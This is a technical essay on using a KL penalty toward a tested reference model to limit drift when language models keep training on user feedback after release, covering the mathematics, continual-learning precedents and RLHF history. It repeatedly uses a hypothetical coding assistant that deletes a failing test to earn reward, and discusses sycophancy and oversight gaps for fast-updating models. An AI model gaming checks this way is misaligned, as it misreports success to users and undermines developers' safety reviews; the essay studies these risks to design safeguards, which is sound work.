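# KL regularization toward a vetted reference policy as a brake on online learning

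## The KL penalty and what it bounds

KL regularization is a technique in reinforcement learning, which trains a system to increase a numerical reward. It subtracts from the reward a penalty that grows as the system's behaviour moves away from that of a reference version. The penalty is based on Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Developers already use it when preparing language models for release, to keep the models fluent and to limit the harm that a flawed reward can do. Some companies have begun to train models after release as well, on data from their users, and the same penalty could act as a brake there. The reference would be the version that the developers tested, and every later version would lose reward for departing from it.

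### A model that changes after its tests

Most language models do not learn while people use them. Developers adjust a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, in large chunks before release, and as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* points out, telling a chatbot that it did well does not change them. Online learning updates the weights during use, based on what happens in that use. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trains its coding model Composer on real users' interactions and can produce a new checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) every five hours. According to Daily Dose of Data Science, the reward signals include whether the user kept a suggested edit or sent a dissatisfied follow-up message. Automated evaluation suites test each candidate before it ships, but people have little time to examine it in five hours.

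Reviews normally apply to one particular model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to internal use and again before public release. A model that keeps training after release has already passed the last of these reviews, so its later versions get no further review unless the developer adds one. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) similarly note in *In-Cell Learning* that a release's benchmark report, integration tests and red-team review (in which testers attack the model on purpose) all refer to one exact set of stored values. They do not claim that this validation carries over to updated versions, even under their own method, which can restore the original file bit for bit.

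The feedback that drives the updates is also imperfect. OpenAI reports that its April 2025 update to GPT-4o added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that this change and several others, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may together have made the model more sycophantic, meaning more prone to flatter users and agree with them.

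A policy is the set of probabilities that a model assigns to its possible outputs in each situation. The learning policy is the one that training keeps changing, and the reference policy is the fixed, vetted one. The proxy reward is the signal that training optimizes, and the true utility is what the designers want. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the proxy reward U as the sum of the true utility V and a reward error X. Suppose a user asks a coding assistant to repair a program that fails one of its tests, and the assistant deletes the test. The user sees no more failures and keeps the edit. U is then high and V is low, so X is large. This is an example of reward hacking, which means raising the proxy reward in ways that do not serve the true utility.

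### The divergence and its direction

For a prompt x, write π(y|x) for the probability that the learning policy assigns to the response y, and π₀(y|x) for the probability under the reference policy. The divergence of the learning policy from the reference is

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y|x) · log [ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ],

where the sum runs over all possible responses. The fraction inside the logarithm is the density ratio: it equals 10 for a response that the learning policy gives ten times as often as the reference does. The KL divergence is therefore the average log density ratio over responses drawn from the learning policy. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. It equals zero when the two policies agree on every response, and it is positive otherwise.

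KL divergence depends on the order of the two policies. If the reference gives a response with probability one in a million and the learning policy gives it half the time, KL(π ‖ π₀) is about 6.2 nats, while KL(π₀ ‖ π) is only about 0.7. If the two probabilities are swapped, so that the learning policy has nearly dropped a response the reference gives half the time, the two values swap as well. The penalty in common use is KL(π ‖ π₀), which penalizes new behaviour heavily and lost behaviour lightly. It is therefore well suited to keeping out actions that the tested model would not have taken, but less suited to preserving useful behaviour, such as asking for confirmation before deleting a file. If the reference asks one time in ten, a learning policy that never asks and otherwise keeps the reference's proportions has a divergence of only 0.11 nats.

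Researchers call the version with the learning policy first the "reverse" KL and the other the "forward" KL. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the forward version as closer to the objective of distillation, which trains one model to match another's output probabilities. He also gives the usual way to estimate the reverse version, since summing over every possible response is infeasible. The trainer samples a complete response from the learning model, adds up the log-probabilities that each model assigns to its tokens (words or pieces of words), and subtracts the reference's total from the learner's. A single sample can give a negative number, but the average over many samples approaches the true divergence. Behaviour too rare to appear in the samples contributes nothing to the estimate.

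### The objective and its solution

Training with a KL penalty maximizes

J(π) = E[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where E[r] is the average reward r of responses drawn from the learning policy and β is a positive coefficient. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, describe β as setting how much reward it takes to justify a given departure from the reference. One nat costs β units of reward. They also fold the penalty into the reward itself. Each response then earns r minus β times its own log density ratio, so a response that the learning policy has made much more frequent than the reference did earns less than its face value.

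Without the penalty, the best policy under the objective puts all its probability on whichever response scores highest. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse, and they stress that it does not depend on a bad reward. Even if r captured human preferences perfectly, the optimum would be a model that repeats one output. With the penalty the optimum keeps the spread of the reference and tilts it:

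π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of π₀(y|x) · exp(r(y)/β) over all responses and makes the probabilities add up to one.

The proof takes a few lines, and *Agentic Monte Carlo (2026)* writes it out for whole trajectories. Pull β out of the objective, so that J is β times the average of r/β − log(π/π₀). Combine the two terms into one logarithm, log [π₀ · exp(r/β) / π]. The numerator is π* multiplied by Z, so the objective becomes

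J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term does not depend on the learning policy. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π*. Korbak and colleagues interpret the result as an instance of Bayes' rule, with the reference as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence.

The outcome can change abruptly with β because β sits inside an exponential. Suppose the coding assistant's reference policy deletes the failing test in one response out of a thousand, and that this response gets a reward of 1 and every other response a reward of 0. With β = 0.5, the factor exp(r/β) is exp(2), about 7.4, and the probability of deleting the test rises from 0.001 to about 0.007. The divergence is less than 0.01 nats. With β = 0.1, the factor is exp(10), about 22,000, the probability rises to about 0.96, and the divergence is about 6.4 nats. At β ≈ 0.145, the model deletes the test in half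 of its responses.

The objective also explains why the probability stops at 0.96. At that probability, the average reward is 0.957 and the penalty is 0.643, a difference of 0.314. Always deleting the test would raise the reward to 1 but also raise the penalty to 0.691, reducing the difference to 0.309.

Actual training may not reach this optimum. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens (2026)* notes that many practical algorithms optimize surrogates that only approximate the objective. Training can also go wrong when the objective is exact. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) construct a problem with one prompt, on which the starting model gives the best response at least one time in six. They train it with REINFORCE, a basic method that raises the probability of responses according to their reward, and use exact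 gradients to eliminate sampling noise. The average reward rises throughout, but the probability of the best response first falls to an exponentially small value and then takes exponentially many steps to recover.

If a KL penalty toward the starting model is weak enough to let the learner end up near the best reward, it does not prevent the fall. According to Huang and colleagues, the penalty becomes significant only after the damage is done. This is plausible given the direction of the divergence. If the learner drops a response that the starting model gives one time in six, and rescales the others to fill the gap, the divergence rises by only 0.18 nats.

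### From tokens to episodes, and from prices to limits

The response in the example was a single event, but a language model produces its output token by token, and an agent at work on a task may produce many thousands of them in one episode. The probability of a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its log density ratio is a sum. Averaging gives the chain rule for KL divergence:

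KL(episode) = E[ Σ KL( π(·|hₜ) ‖ π₀(·|hₜ) ) ],

where hₜ stands for everything that precedes token t and the average runs over episodes that the learning policy generates. Text that enters from outside, such as a user's reply or the output of a command, has the same probability under both policies once the history is the same, so it drops out.

A small per-token divergence can add up to a large total. An average of 0.01 nats per token comes to 10 nats over a thousand tokens, more than the 6.4 nats that changed the test-deleting response from rare to typical. A divergence figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it is per token or per episode. The divergence, as Kwa and colleagues define it, is also averaged only over histories that the learning policy reaches, so a situation that the reference would often encounter but the learning policy now avoids adds nothing to the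 total.

The penalty discussed so far discourages divergence, whereas a KL budget sets a hard upper limit on it, per token, per episode or over the model's lifetime. For a given reward, the best policy within a budget has the same tilted form as π*, with β chosen so that the policy uses the full budget. In the coding example, a budget of 1 nat lets the probability of deleting the test rise to about 0.22, as would a penalty with β ≈ 0.18.

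A KL penalty and a KL budget respond differently when the reward changes. Suppose a fault in the feedback system multiplies the reward for deleting the test by ten. Under a penalty with β = 0.5, the probability of that response rises from 0.007 to more than 0.9999, while under the 1-nat budget it stays at 0.22. A large enough reward can always overcome a penalty, and in online learning nobody knows in advance how large the erroneous rewards will be. The drawback of the budget is that it restricts good changes as firmly as bad ones.

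Many training set-ups fall between a fixed penalty and a strict budget. Kwa and colleagues note that developers often adjust β during training to keep the divergence near a target, which makes the penalty act much like a budget. Even a strict budget limits the average reward only if extreme rewards are rare enough, and they are not when the reward error is heavy-tailed.

### A fixed anchor or a moving one

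Lambert notes that the reference is usually the model before reinforcement learning, but can also be an earlier checkpoint from the same training run. A training method described as using a "KL penalty" may therefore have a fixed reference or one that changes during training.

Many reinforcement learning algorithms also limit how far each new policy moves from the one that collected the data, but they do so because their estimates of which actions are good become unreliable further away. Huang and colleagues propose resetting the reference to the latest policy at regular intervals for another reason. With a fixed reference, getting within a small margin of the best achievable reward requires a β of about the same size as that margin, and such a weak penalty leaves room for the collapse they describe. With resets, each step can use a strong penalty, and the learner still reaches the best reward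 in the end.

For a brake, this is exactly the difficulty. If training solves every step exactly, Huang and colleagues show, the policy after t resets is proportional to π₀ · exp(t · r/β). Five steps with β = 0.5 lead to the same place as one step with β = 0.1. In the coding example:

| Update (β = 0.5, reference reset each time) | Probability of deleting the test | KL from the previous policy (nats) | KL from the original reference (nats) |
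|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.007 | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| 2 | 0.052 | 0.058 | 0.155 |
| 3 | 0.288 | 0.289 | 1.39 |
| 4 | 0.749 | 0.455 | 4.61 |
| 5 | 0.957 | 0.158 | 6.43 |

Each of the five updates moves the policy by at most half a nat, and their KL divergences sum to less than one nat, but the final policy is 6.43 nats from the original. KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality, so small individual steps do not bound the total drift. With a new checkpoint every five hours, five updates take about a day.

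One rule can contain both charges. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback (2024)* analyses an update that penalizes divergence from a fixed reference and from the latest policy at once, with the solution

πₜ₊₁ ∝ π₀^(αη) · πₜ^(1−αη) · exp(η · Q).

Here η is the learning rate, α is the strength of the fixed anchor and Q is the estimated value of a response, later turns included. When there is only one turn, Q is the reward r, and the updates converge to π₀ · exp(r/α) / Z, which is the earlier closed form with α in place of β. With α = 0.5, the probability of deleting the test stays near 0.007 however many updates follow. The term for the latest policy affects how fast the updates converge but not the final policy, which depends on the fixed anchor.

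### What the bound covers

By Pinsker's inequality, the share of responses that show any given behaviour can differ from a fixed reference policy's share by at most the square root of half the KL divergence between the two policies. A divergence of 0.02 nats for the whole response, averaged over the prompts, allows a shift of at most 10 percentage points. At 2 nats the limit is 100 points, which rules out nothing. Because the bound applies to averages, behaviour can still change a lot on a few prompts while the average divergence stays small.

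The penalty rules out a response entirely only if the reference assigns it a probability of exactly zero. Any positive probability under the learning policy then makes the divergence infinite, and the closed form, which multiplies the reference probability by a finite number, also gives zero. Language models almost never assign exactly zero, because their last step is a softmax, which exponentiates a score for every possible token and divides by the total, and the exponential of a finite score is always positive. If the reference gives a response once in a trillion times, a policy that always gives it has a divergence of 27.6 nats. At β = 0.1, a reward advantage of about 2.8 is enough to offset the penalty. Developers who want a true prohibition have to build it in separately. Korbak and colleagues mention one way, which is to multiply the reference by a filter that is 0 for forbidden outputs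 and 1 for all others.

The penalty does not restrict the direction of change within the divergence it allows. Suppose the rare response had been a correct repair that the reference found once in a thousand attempts. Raising its probability to 0.96 would have produced the same KL divergence of 6.4 nats. Only the proxy reward distinguishes the repair from the deletion, and the penalty was added because of errors in that reward.

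The bound also doesn't cover prompts that never come up in training. A model uses the same weights for every prompt, so an update made on programming questions can alter its answers to medical ones, and no term in the objective measures that change. Some evidence suggests that the measured divergence is informative beyond its own prompts. Lambert reports work by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, who trained models on new tasks and measured the divergence between the original and trained policies on the new task's data alone. It correlated strongly with how much the models forgot of their earlier tasks (R² = 0.96). That is a good reason to monitor the divergence, but a correlation across a particular set of training runs is not a bound, and none of those runs involved selection for behaviour that appears only on other prompts. Their divergence also puts the original policy first, whereas the penalty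 puts it second.

The penalty does not limit how far the weights move. It depends only on output probabilities, and two checkpoints with very different weights can agree on every prompt that the trainer measured. Limiting the weights would not guarantee that the model still predicts text well. Liu and colleagues work with models whose weights have been rounded to 4 bits, and they confine each weight to the interval that rounds to its stored value. When they forced an update that had already gone wrong during training back into those intervals, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was about 2.1 million. By comparison, a released 4-bit model in the same work has a perplexity of 11 on one collection of text and 29 on another.

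## Distillation in continual learning as a precedent

Researchers in continual learning, the study of models that learn one task after another, were keeping models close to earlier versions of themselves years before large language model chatbots came into wide use. They wanted to prevent catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new task destroys a skill the model already had. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) traces the problem to shared weights, because training on a new task changes weights that an earlier one depended on.

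A network can forget a task even when it has the capacity to learn that task alongside others. In *Experience Replay for Continual Learning*, Rolnick, Ahuja and colleagues (2018) trained networks on three tasks in DeepMind Lab, a set of simulated environments. On one task, a puzzle with keys and doors, a network that learned only that task averaged a score of 19.9 over its training, and a network that learned all three tasks at once averaged 20.6. When the network cycled through the tasks one at a time, with the same total experience, its average fell to 10.9, and its score on each task collapsed as soon as training moved to another.

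### Learning without Forgetting

Mixing old data into the new training keeps a model from losing its old abilities, but that data may be proprietary, too large to keep, or never recorded. *Learning without Forgetting* (Li and Hoiem, 2016) presents a method for image classifiers that needs only the new data and the old model.

Suppose a network recognizes 1,000 kinds of object and its developer wants it to recognize bird species as well. The developer first runs every bird photograph through the original network and records the probabilities it assigns to the 1,000 old labels. The labels need not fit the pictures, since the numbers serve only as a record of how the old network responds. The developer then adds an output layer for the birds and trains that layer alone, with everything else frozen, until it stops improving. Finally, all the weights train together on the loss

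L = L_new + λ · L_old + R.

Here L_new is the usual penalty for misnaming the bird and R discourages large weights. The coefficient λ, which Li and Hoiem set to 1 in most experiments, determines how much the old responses count. The distillation term is

L_old = −Σ p₀(i) · log p(i),

where p₀(i) is the recorded probability of old label i and p(i) is the probability the network assigns to it now. Because the recorded probabilities are constants, minimizing this sum is the same as minimizing KL(p₀ ‖ p). The reference comes first, so the direction is the reverse of the one in the common KL penalty, and the average runs over new-task images only.

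To give unlikely labels more influence, Li and Hoiem take the square root of every probability in both sets of outputs and rescale each set to add up to one, so that 0.99 and 0.01 become about 0.91 and 0.09. Several other ways of comparing the two sets worked almost as well.

The similarity of the new images to the old ones mattered much more. The table gives the percentage points of accuracy that one network design lost on its old task, for three pairs of tasks. Joint training, which also uses the old data, shows how much accuracy the network could have kept.

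| Old task, then new task | Ordinary fine-tuning | Learning without Forgetting | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects (ImageNet), then similar objects (VOC) | 1.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Scenes (Places365), then bird species (CUB) | 8.4 | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| Objects (ImageNet), then handwritten digits (MNIST) | 10.1 | 7.3 | 0.1 |

Distillation halved the small loss in old-task performance when the new task involved similar objects. The loss was much larger when the new task was recognizing handwritten digits, and more than 70 percent of it remained, even though joint training shows that the network had ample room for both tasks. Li and Hoiem expected this, because the old network's responses to digits are a poor guide to its responses to photographs. Distillation interfered little with learning the new task. In four of the seven pairs they tested, the network trained with distillation did slightly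 better on the new task than the one trained with ordinary fine-tuning.

When several tasks were added in sequence, the current network recomputed the recorded responses for each new task. The reference therefore moved, as it does when training resets a KL penalty's reference to the latest policy. Accuracy on old tasks declined more slowly than with fine-tuning but fell behind joint training as tasks accumulated.

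Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed elastic weight consolidation, which anchors the weights instead of the outputs. It adds the term Σ (λ/2) · Fᵢ · (θᵢ − θᵢ*)² to the loss for the new task, where θᵢ* is the value of weight i after the old task. Fᵢ, the weight's Fisher information, measures how sensitive the network's old-task output is to that weight, so changes to the most important weights are penalized most. The method is related to distillation because, for small changes, ½ · Σ Fᵢ · (θᵢ − θᵢ*)² approximates the KL divergence between old and new outputs on the old task's data, if one ignores interactions between weights. Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested it on a series of handwritten-digit tasks, each with the pixels scrambled in a fixed way, and the network learned new tasks while keeping old ones. An equal penalty on every weight protected the first task but left too little capacity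 to learn the second. Li and Hoiem also got worse results with an equal penalty than with distillation, and they note that many small changes in weights can produce a large change in output.

### Anchors for agents that keep learning

In reinforcement learning the data can shift even within one task, because the agent's own behaviour determines what it sees. Rolnick and colleagues call their method CLEAR (Continual Learning with Experience And Replay). The agent stores what it saw, what it did, what reward it got and what probabilities its policy gave to each action at the time. Half of the training data is new and half comes from this store. Both halves train the agent in the ordinary way, and the replayed half adds the term

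L_cloning = Σ μ(a|h) · log [ μ(a|h) / π(a|h) ],

where μ is the policy that produced the stored experience, π is the current policy, a is an action and h is the situation. This is KL(μ ‖ π), again with the older policy first. A second term does the same for the agent's estimates of future reward.

Rolnick and colleagues put the old policy first in the KL divergence so that the current policy keeps some probability on every action the old one might have taken. This order penalizes lost behaviour much more heavily than the reverse. If a vetted coding assistant asks for confirmation one time in ten before deleting a file, and the updated one asks one time in 10,000, the divergence is 0.60 nats with the vetted policy first and 0.10 with the updated policy first. However, putting the old policy first penalizes new behaviour only lightly.

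CLEAR averaged 18.1 on the key puzzle, compared with 10.9 for plain sequential training. Without the cloning terms it averaged 16.6, and on all three tasks replay alone accounted for roughly four-fifths or more of the improvement. When the replay buffer could hold 5 million of the 900 million frames, the agent forgot only slightly more. On a sequence of Atari games, CLEAR did significantly better than elastic weight consolidation.

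CLEAR's reference is the wrong one for a safety anchor, though, because it records whatever the agent was doing at the time. The store keeps a uniform sample of the agent's whole history, so if the agent gathers nine times as much experience after release as before, nine-tenths of the reference is behaviour that nobody vetted. Rolnick and colleagues count this shift toward later policies as an advantage, because those policies are better at the tasks. That is reasonable when the score can be trusted. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) argues more generally that the protection from rehearsal depends on what the stored experience preserves.

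Kaplanis, Shanahan and Clopath (2019), in *Policy Consolidation for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, wanted a method that does not need to know when one task ends and the next begins. Models that learn from live use are in the same position. Their agent consists of a visible network, which chooses the actions, and seven hidden networks behind it that change more and more slowly. Write π₁ for the visible policy, π₂ to π₈ for the hidden ones, and "old" for a copy from before the current update. The agent maximizes its reward minus two groups of penalties:

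- Σ β · ω^(k−1) · KL(πₖ ‖ πₖ,old), which limits how far each network moves in one update. With β = 0.5 and ω = 4, the coefficient rises from 0.5 for the visible network to 8,192 for the deepest one.
- ω₁₂ · KL(π₁ ‖ π₂,old) and similar terms further down the chain, which pull each network toward its neighbours.

The learning policy is the first argument of these KL terms, as in the common KL penalty. Kaplanis and colleagues found that order more stable for the limits on each update. They compute every term on the states the visible policy has just encountered.

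They compared this agent with versions of PPO, a standard algorithm that limits how far the policy moves in each update. In one experiment, two simulated humanoid tasks alternated every million steps. None of the PPO agents learned both, while the agent with hidden networks kept improving on both. In another, agents learned simulated sumo by playing against themselves. The final agent with hidden networks beat almost all its earlier versions. PPO agents with a weak KL penalty toward their latest policy lost to many of their earlier versions, a drift one would expect when the anchor moves at every step. PPO agents with a strong penalty forgot little but were weaker than the agent with hidden networks at every stage of training.

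The hidden networks did not contain a usable copy of the old agent. When Kaplanis and colleagues let them act on one of the humanoid tasks, every network's performance fell soon after training switched to the other task. They attribute this to the penalties comparing single actions rather than whole sequences of actions. The penalties also don't measure differences in situations that the visible policy no longer visits. A frozen checkpoint avoids this problem because training never changes it. Kaplanis and colleagues also describe the equal weighting of all situations as a limitation, and suggest giving more weight to those where the choice of action is crucial.

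### KL divergence as a predictor of forgetting

In these methods, researchers added an anchor deliberately. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, tested how much models forget without one. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. They compared supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given answers, with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that scores each response against others to the same prompt. They ran GRPO with a reward for success only and no KL penalty. Because the settings affect the trade-off between learning new skills and retaining old ones, they trained dozens of models and compared the best trade-offs each method reached. Reinforcement learning left scores on unrelated benchmarks nearly unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning lowered them, most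 sharply in mathematics.

To find out why, Shenfeld and colleagues built a small experiment that they could run to completion. They trained a three-layer network to tell whether a handwritten digit was odd or even and to classify pictures of clothing. They then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even image, so many different policies could score perfectly. Forgetting followed the same curve against KL(π₀ ‖ π) on the digits for both training methods, with an R² of 0.96. The same kind of fit on the language models gives an R² of 0.71, and they attribute the lower value to noise in estimating the divergence and the accuracy.

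With the learning policy first in the KL divergence, as in the common penalty, the R² on the small network was 0.93, so the order made little difference there. Measures of weight change reached an R² of only 0.34 to 0.58. Some networks changed a lot without forgetting, and others forgot after small changes.

A correlation alone does not show that the divergence causes the forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore found the perfectly accurate labelling of the digits that was closest to the original network's and taught it to a network with supervised fine-tuning. That network forgot less than the one trained by reinforcement learning. This is good evidence that, at least on a small network, what the model learns to output matters more than the algorithm that teaches it. They say they cannot explain the mechanism and do not know whether the relationship holds for the largest models.

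They attribute the advantage of reinforcement learning to its being on-policy, meaning that the model trains on its own current outputs. Reinforcement learning raises the probability of responses the model already gives, whereas supervised fine-tuning pulls the model toward answers from another source. To test this explanation, they compared four training methods on the science questions. The two on-policy methods reached the same accuracy as the two that used outside data, with much smaller divergence. Whether a method also trained on wrong answers made little difference.

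Part of the argument is exact. Suppose the reference policy answers a prompt correctly with probability c, and write π_c for the reference with its wrong answers removed and the rest rescaled to add up to one. Any policy q that is always correct then satisfies

KL(q ‖ π₀) = KL(q ‖ π_c) + log(1/c).

The minimum divergence is log(1/c), and only π_c attains it. If the reference is right 30 percent of the time (c = 0.3), the minimum is 1.2 nats. If the training data contain only one kind of correct answer, which the reference gives one time in a hundred, a model that learns to give only that kind diverges from the reference by at least 4.6 nats. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the closest always-correct policy available, under conditions that include a convex set of possible policies. Real neural networks may not meet those conditions.

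In the formula, "correct" means whatever the reward accepts. If a coding assistant's reference policy repairs a program one time in ten and deletes the failing test one time in a thousand, and both earn full reward, π_c deletes the test in about 1 percent of responses. If the reference can never repair the program, π_c always deletes the test, so the closest policy is harmless only when the reference already had an acceptable way to earn the reward.

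Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning in Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on general-knowledge questions, supervised fine-tuning raised its score on those questions by 11.1 points but lowered its average on other tasks by 38.5. GRPO raised the score by 14.6 points and left the average on other tasks almost unchanged. Removing the KL penalty from GRPO made little difference to either the gains or the losses, except in Llama models trained to follow instructions. Chen and colleagues credit the on-policy data for the reduced forgetting.

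The result is limited evidence about strong penalties, because the penalty coefficient was only 0.05 and the reward was 0 or 1. With these values, the closed form for the best policy multiplies the probability of a correct response relative to a wrong one by exp(20), about 485 million. The optimum is therefore practically π_c, which is also where Shenfeld and colleagues' theorem puts training without any penalty, so the penalty could hardly have held the models back.

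Chen and colleagues also write that the link between KL divergence and forgetting does not always hold in their experiments. In one exception, models forgot severely after training on correct responses sampled from the initial model, even though those samples come from π_c, the closest always-correct policy. When trained for two passes on the same limited set of samples, a model may learn those particular answers rather than the distribution they came from. When the model generated fresh data at the start of each pass, it forgot little or nothing. Feedback on a recently released checkpoint should resemble this fresh data, as long as the model trains on its own outputs and not on text that users wrote.

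Their explanation also uses KL divergence, but relative to a different policy, the target. Supervised fine-tuning minimizes KL(target ‖ model), and reinforcement learning minimizes KL(model ‖ target). Lambert attributes the difference to where the samples come from, which is the target in supervised fine-tuning and the model in reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues simulated both objectives with simple bell curves. When the learner had a single peak, the reinforcement learning objective caused slightly more forgetting. When it had one peak for old knowledge and another for the new task, the reinforcement learning objective moved the new-task peak and left the old one almost intact, while the supervised objective took probability from the old peak. They consider the two-peaked case closer to a real language model.

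Some methods from 2026 combine on-policy data with distillation. In self-distillation, the teacher is the same model, an earlier version of it, or the same model with extra information in its prompt. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) uses feedback such as error messages as the extra information. For the same gain on programming problems, models trained this way kept more of their ability on three other benchmarks than models trained with GRPO. Fine-tuning on responses written by the initial teacher did worse on both gain and retention. How well such methods prevent forgetting is in dispute. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) describes near-seamless continual learning as something the methods "have claimed", and *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) examines the limits of on-policy self-distillation in continual training. Even a method that retained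 skills perfectly would not keep the model close to a vetted version if the teacher changed with the student.

### From preserving skills to preserving safety

Much of this work is useful for a safety anchor. An anchor on outputs needs only a frozen copy of the vetted model, and it controls behaviour more directly than an anchor on weights. Measuring the divergence on current data takes little compute and gives a warning of losses on other data. Developers could also borrow from replay by keeping a fixed collection of important prompts with the vetted model's recorded outputs and including it in every update, which the common penalty does not do. Li and Hoiem propose a similar collection of unlabelled images to represent old tasks. With the reference as the first argument of the KL divergence, such a term would resist the loss of useful habits, such as asking for confirmation, in situations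 that rarely arise in live use.

The evidence, however, is about average performance on sampled inputs. Chen and colleagues included two safety datasets among the tasks that a model might forget, but their main measure averages the loss over all those tasks. A model could maintain that average and still stop refusing in a case where refusal is needed only once in 100,000 conversations.

The learners in these experiments also had no incentive to exploit gaps in the anchor. Li and Hoiem's new labels were correct, and damage to the old task was a side effect of learning them. Shenfeld's and Chen's language models earned reward for answers that the researchers could check. A model that learns from flawed user feedback does have this incentive, because training reinforces any response whose reward outweighs its KL penalty, even if the reward was given in error. Shenfeld and colleagues recommend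 explicitly aiming to keep KL divergence low during training, and their results support this where the reward is accurate. They did not test whether low divergence still predicts good behaviour when training selects the policy near the reference that best exploits a faulty reward.

Even without such a learner, the theory lacks a bound on how well a model performs its old task when training has preserved its outputs only on data from outside that task. Li and Hoiem left this to future work. A developer who anchors a model on this week's user traffic needs such a bound for every situation the traffic does not contain.

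## The KL penalty in reinforcement learning from human feedback

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a model fitted to people's choices between outputs, which makes reward hacking possible. The KL penalty became standard in RLHF partly to limit reward hacking, and partly because early systems needed it to keep producing readable text.

### From melodies to language models

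Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, began with a network trained to predict the next note of a melody. Its melodies wandered and repeated notes. The rules of music theory could supply a reward, but they don't capture everything that makes a melody good. Earlier projects had used a pre-trained network only as a starting point, and reinforcement learning then overwrote much of what it knew. Jaques and colleagues instead kept a frozen copy of the pre-trained network and trained a second one to maximize

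E[r]/c − KL(π ‖ π₀),

which is the usual penalized objective divided by the coefficient, here called c.

Jaques and colleagues also tried a simpler reward, which added the log-probability of each note under the frozen network to the score from the music rules. The best policy for that reward always plays the highest-scoring note. The KL version adds a −log π term that rewards variety, so its best policy remains random. Listeners in a study found the new melodies more pleasing than those of the original network. When the method was applied to a network that generates molecules as strings of characters, a higher share of its strings described valid molecules.

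In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied the penalty to a pretrained language model, a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. People chose the best of four outputs, and the researchers trained a reward model to predict those choices. They then used PPO to train the policy on the predicted reward minus the KL penalty.

Ziegler and colleagues gave two main reasons for the penalty, besides encouraging variety. The first was coherence. They wrote that without the penalty, optimizing a sentiment score would produce incoherent text. In one task, the model continued a book passage in a positive tone and people judged only the tone, so the penalty had to keep the text sensible and on topic. The second was the accuracy of the reward model. It had learned from labels on text that the original model wrote, so its scores became less reliable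 as the policy moved away from such text.

After training on about 5,000 human comparisons for positive tone, the model produced continuations that labelers preferred to the original model's in 88 percent of cases. The summarization model trained on 60,000 labels copied whole sentences from the source 71 percent of the time for Reddit posts and 98 percent for news articles. Labelers still preferred its summaries to human-written ones on 96 percent of the posts and 84 percent of the articles. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that labelers were checking for copying as a quick test of accuracy. Copied sentences are fluent, and the original model already copied some of the time, so the penalty for departing from it probably did little to discourage copying.

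The penalty was also weak. Ziegler and colleagues scaled the reward to have a standard deviation of 1 on the original model's outputs and set β to 0.03 for Reddit posts. With that β, a reward increase of one standard deviation offsets the penalty for about 33 nats of divergence.

### Steering toward a target

Training runs with the same β sometimes ended at very different divergences, which made them hard to compare. For the two tasks of continuing a passage, Ziegler and colleagues therefore adjusted β during training with a simple controller:

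e = (KL − target) / target, limited to the range −0.2 to 0.2

β_next = β · (1 + 0.1 · e)

β rises when the measured divergence is above the target, pulling the policy back, and falls when the divergence is below it. The targets were 10 nats for positive tone and 6 nats for vivid description. Each continuation was 24 tokens, so 10 nats is about 0.4 nats per token.

The controller would need changes to serve as a brake on a model that learns from live use. It can alter β by at most 2 percent per update. If a fault in the feedback multiplied every reward by ten, β would need more than a hundred updates to rise tenfold and restore the balance. The controller also lowers β whenever the KL divergence is below the target. When the policy stays close to the reference because little is worth learning, β keeps falling until small differences in reward, including errors, are enough to move the policy.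 Leaving β unchanged below the target would avoid this.

Ziegler and colleagues also tried to keep the reward model accurate by collecting new labels on the current policy's outputs and retraining it 19 times during a run. This helped with summaries but made little difference to the continuations. It also made quality control harder, because some of a poor labeler's work might already have been used in training by the time they identified the person. They recommended collecting a batch of feedback, training against a frozen reward model, and then collecting the next batch. A developer who updates a model every few hours on user feedback has the same problem, with less time to find bad feedback before training on it.

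### Overoptimization measured

How far a policy can safely move depends on when the reward model stops being accurate. Measuring that with people would take a very large number of labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. In each of 100,000 pairs of responses, they labeled the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs and kept the rest for testing. They then optimized a language model against a proxy and recorded the gold score, which the optimization did not use.

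They optimized with PPO, using no KL penalty in most runs, and with best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling from the original policy is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 nats for n = 1,000.

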